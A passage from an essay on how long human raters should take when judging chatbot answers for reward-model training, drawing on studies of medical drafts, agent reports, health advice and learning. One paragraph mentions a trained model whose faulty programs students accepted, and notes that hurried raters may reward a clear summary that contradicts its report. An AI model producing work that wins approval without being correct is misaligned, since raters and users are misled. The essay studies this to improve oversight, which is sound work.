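Mistakes in most look-ups do little harm, and the look-ups are easy to repeat, which supports the view that rater time limits should match users' attention. The preference for short answers also seems to serve users well here. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) gave 126 people maths and trivia questions, along with step-by-step plans written by language models. People chose which of two plans they thought would help them more, then received one of the two at random. They had three minutes to find the answer, with a calculator for maths or a Wikipedia search for trivia.

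People preferred plans with fewer steps for both maths and trivia questions. Shorter plans helped with trivia, but length made no detectable difference in maths. Overall, people were poor judges of which plans would help. The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for only 52% of maths questions and 56% of trivia questions, compared with 50% for guessing. People also did about as well with a plan they had rejected as with one they had chosen, so differences in taste don't fully explain the poor predictions.

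In one case, two plans for finding the film-maker Andrew Stanton's notable works were nearly identical, but one told users to look for "major films" and the other for the "biggest box office hit". Most people preferred the second plan, but the search tool sent five of the people using it to the wrong page. Users of the second plan were right 67% of the time, compared with 100% for the first. The fault was much easier to find by trying the plan than by reading it.

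These were plans for finding answers, not answers, so the results apply only indirectly to ratings of chatbot replies. They suggest that a short limit is reasonable for judging the length of a look-up answer, but someone should also check the fact against a source, which often takes less than a minute. If a person will act on the answer, as with a dose or a legal deadline, even a short question needs the same care as any other advice.

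Listeners to a voice assistant have less control than readers. If the assistant speaks 150 words a minute, the kidney warning in answer B ends after 44 seconds, and the listener can't scan ahead for "-pril". All of answer C takes 24 seconds. Listeners can ask the assistant to repeat itself, but only if they realise they missed something. A rater should therefore hear the answer once at normal speed instead of reading it, so that the length of the recording sets the time limit. How much checking an answer needs depends on the stakes, as it does for text.

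### Drafts that the user will edit

A draft seems safer than a finished answer because the user will read it before sending it. This check works well when the user already knows the facts. For example, someone who asks for a wedding toast will notice if the groom's name is wrong. The best evidence on riskier drafts comes from medicine, where chatbots draft doctors' replies to patients.

PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

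Doctors do better in some other settings. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded appointments, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In one simulation, clinicians averaged four and a half minutes editing each note. Clinicians usually know what happened at the appointment, which makes mistakes easier to spot, but omissions can still be hard for them to notice, as they are for raters.

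Drafted replies save little time. Clinicians in a New York study replied about 20 seconds (7%) faster with a draft, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. If drafts cause one extra unnoticed error in every 1,000 replies, they save clinicians about five and a half hours per error. They are worthwhile only if that time is worth more than the harm from the error, most of which falls on the patient.

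AI-drafted replies may not even save time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of real use in which doctors with drafts spent longer reading messages and no less time replying. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Dutch-speaking clinicians started from a draft for 58% of the 919 messages they sent, but only 227 of the 919, about a quarter, kept more than a tenth of the suggested text.

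A hurried rater may like a draft that the user would have to rewrite. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with replies that expert clinicians wrote without their usual time pressure. Drafts from three small open models, given minimal instructions, covered only 26% of what the clinicians wrote, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. The models were especially poor at asking patients for missing information. The other 93% wasn't necessarily wrong, because clinicians can answer the same message in different ways. But the results suggest that it is better to ask raters how much the user would have to add, delete or correct than to ask which draft they prefer.

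Someone who does the user's job can judge a draft's tone and structure fairly quickly. The facts need a careful check, because the doctors in Biro's experiment often left errors in the drafts even though they were qualified to correct them.

### Code and reports that few people read in full

An 8,000-word report from an AI agent takes 33 minutes to read, while a 300-word summary takes 75 seconds. If reading only the summary adds a 2% chance of missing an error, it still saves time on average as long as the error would waste less than about 27 hours, so a busy manager is often right to skip the rest. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about people who accept plausible answers with little checking. Participants in its study had 15 minutes for complex tasks, so they may have been managing their time rather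 than trusting the chatbot too much.

But a rater who spends only 75 seconds, as the manager does, would reward a clear summary even if the report contradicted it. One rater therefore needs enough time to check the sources and calculations, perhaps for a sample of reports, while another can judge the summary in 75 seconds.

Running a program reveals some faults quickly, but others can go unnoticed for months, such as one that exposes customers' data and harms people who never used the agent. Developers can't be relied on to catch such faults, since Wu and colleagues found that even those who review code closely often approve an agent's actions without a close look. Ten minutes can also be too short for a rater, since the students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues accepted nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs. Raters can reasonably make quick judgements about how clearly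 an agent explains its changes, but the code needs automatic tests and, where a fault could do serious harm, a reviewer with no time limit.

### Health, legal and financial advice

Errors in medical advice can be harmful, slow to appear and impossible to undo, so there is a strong case for careful checking. But an accurate answer doesn't guarantee that the user will make a good decision. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026).

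Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as one in which a student develops a sudden, severe headache. For each scenario, they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each participant received up to two scenarios and, for each, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

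The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

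People using a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, so some of their knowledge was lost before users had any good advice to read. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined, the user's first message left out important information. A careful doctor rating the chatbot's reply might find it reasonable given what the user had written. Raters would therefore need to reward chatbots for asking useful questions, such as which blood pressure tablets the person takes.

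Much of the remaining loss occurred after the chatbot had mentioned the right condition. Chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions people named in their final answers, 39% were relevant, so people were only slightly better than chance at picking the good suggestions. A doctor might credit a chatbot for listing meningitis, even though the person with the headache has no way to tell that meningitis matters most.

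Participants could send as many messages as they liked, so a strict time limit doesn't explain these results. However, a flat payment of £2.25 gave them little reason to take longer. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But the chatbots named a relevant condition in nearly 95% of cases when they had the full scenario, so lack of medical knowledge wasn't the main problem.

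The study also gives reason to doubt that AI models can replace human readers in tests. When the researchers had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but its results for each scenario didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. A developer who tests medical answers only on simulated readers could therefore overestimate how well the answers work.

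The results favour an untimed check by experts, followed by a timed test of what people without medical training decide to do.

Legal and financial advice probably also calls for careful judgements. Someone asking about a dismissal may not know that the date on the letter matters, and someone moving a pension may not discover a mistake for years. Bad advice can also affect a spouse or child who never saw it.

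### Hurried experts and hurried novices

Experts can compare an AI's answer with what they already know, but hurry makes them rely more on the AI's answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

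The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the harm from time pressure. But in about 7% of cases, an expert whose unaided estimate was right accepted a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure made these errors larger but no more common. More experienced experts, and those more confident in their unaided estimates, relied less on the AI.

A hurried expert therefore needs a short answer that makes its basis easy to check. A nurse asking about ibuprofen might want only this: "NSAID plus ACE inhibitor, ARB or diuretic: risk of kidney injury. Prefer paracetamol." A patient may not know that ibuprofen is an NSAID or that ramipril is an ACE inhibitor, and reading the note for longer wouldn't help much. The patient needs plain words and a clear instruction, as in C.

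Raters should resemble the people who will use the answers. A nurse with a realistic time limit can judge whether an answer for nurses is quick to use, but testing an answer for patients requires someone without medical training.

Novices also differ from each other. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how often they followed bad advice. On hard puzzles with a countdown, the group that followed more bad advice was right 55% of the time when the advice came first and 70% of the time when participants had to answer first. The other group was about as accurate either way, and faster when the advice came first. All the participants were new to the task, so the difference wasn't due to expertise. The researchers could tell the groups apart from the first half of the session, but only because they knew which advice was bad, information a chatbot usually lacks.

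### Learning

Learners may prefer an answer that does the task for them, even if it teaches them less. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water contamination it had caused. Participants had seven documents and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision. Depending on their group, they could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, the whole time or not at all.

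Essays earned points for valid arguments and for citing and assessing the documents, and lost points for errors. Participants then tried to summarise the documents from memory, for up to seven points.

| Chatbot access | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Recall score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
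| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who got it only at the end. With 30 minutes the pattern reversed, although none of the differences between individual groups was statistically significant. People who had the chatbot throughout the 30 minutes also remembered significantly less than those who never had it.

Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between the groups. If learners can't tell how much a chatbot has helped or hindered them, their preferences are weak evidence of learning, however long they spend on an answer. A teacher who reads the answer carefully can check its accuracy but can't see what a student will remember. To measure that, a developer would have to test students without the chatbot, preferably some time later. Zhi and colleagues tested recall immediately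 after the task, so the long-term effect could be larger or smaller.

The results also show why the user's purpose matters. A councillor with ten minutes to prepare for a meeting and a student practising how to weigh evidence might type the same request, but the councillor may benefit from a ready-made summary, while the student may be better off without one.

### One model for every use

Developers usually train one general chatbot for all these uses. A single time limit for raters is simplest, but it suits few of the uses. One minute is more than a rater needs to check an actor's name and far too little to check an agent's report.

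Time limits work better when they are set by type of request. The reward model receives the question as well as the answer, so it can learn to favour brief answers about films and carefully checked ones about medicines. Sorting the requests is difficult, though. "Can I take ibuprofen for a sore back while I'm on blood pressure tablets?" seems like a quick look-up, and a system that sorted questions by length would send it to the 20-second raters. Sorting by the most serious plausible error in the answer would send it to a pharmacist instead.

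Questions that are hard to sort should go to the careful raters, because rushing a question can do more harm than spending too long on it. At $15 an hour, spending five minutes instead of 20 seconds on a trivia question wastes $1.17. Rushing a medical question in 20 seconds saves the same amount but can train the chatbot to leave out a warning in thousands of later answers.

Sorting by type still can't separate a nurse from a patient who asks the same question. Suppose 80% of nurses prefer the short clinical note to C, while 90% of patients prefer C. If half the labels come from each group, 55% of them favour C. The reward model learns a gap of only 0.20 in C's favour, as if the two answers were almost equally good for everyone. If each label also records the assumed reader and the reward model receives that information, the model can learn a gap of 1.39 in favour of the note for nurses and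 2.20 in favour of C for patients.

The chatbot then has to work out who is asking. It can use what the user has already said, or ask, but it will sometimes have to guess. The clinical note has 13 words and C has 61, so the note saves 12 seconds of reading. If one reader in ten is a patient, and one patient in ten misunderstands the note, the note adds a 1% chance of error. Saving 12 seconds is worth that risk only if an error does less harm than losing 20 minutes. For a question about drug interactions, the chatbot should treat the reader as a patient unless it has good evidence otherwise.

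Recording the reader also creates a risk. If hurried raters supply the labels for hurried readers, the chatbot may learn that accuracy matters less to people who are short of time. The label should affect an answer's length, wording and order, while the type of request determines how thoroughly someone checks it. For the uses discussed here, that leads to the following arrangements:

| Use | Deciding features | Favoured approach |
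|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes look-ups | Errors are cheap and easy to correct | Short time limit, plus a quick check against a source |
| Voice answers | Listeners can't scan ahead | Rater hears the answer once; checking depends on the stakes |
| Drafts | Users can fix what they know, but recipients may bear missed errors | Someone like the user estimates the editing needed; careful check of the facts |
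| Agents' code and reports | Few people read everything, and some faults appear late | Tests and untimed review of the work; timed reading of the summary |
| Health, legal and financial advice | Errors are costly, slow to appear and hard to undo | Untimed expert check, then a test of what ordinary users decide |
| Learning | Learners can't easily tell how much they have learned | Accuracy check, then a later test without the chatbot |
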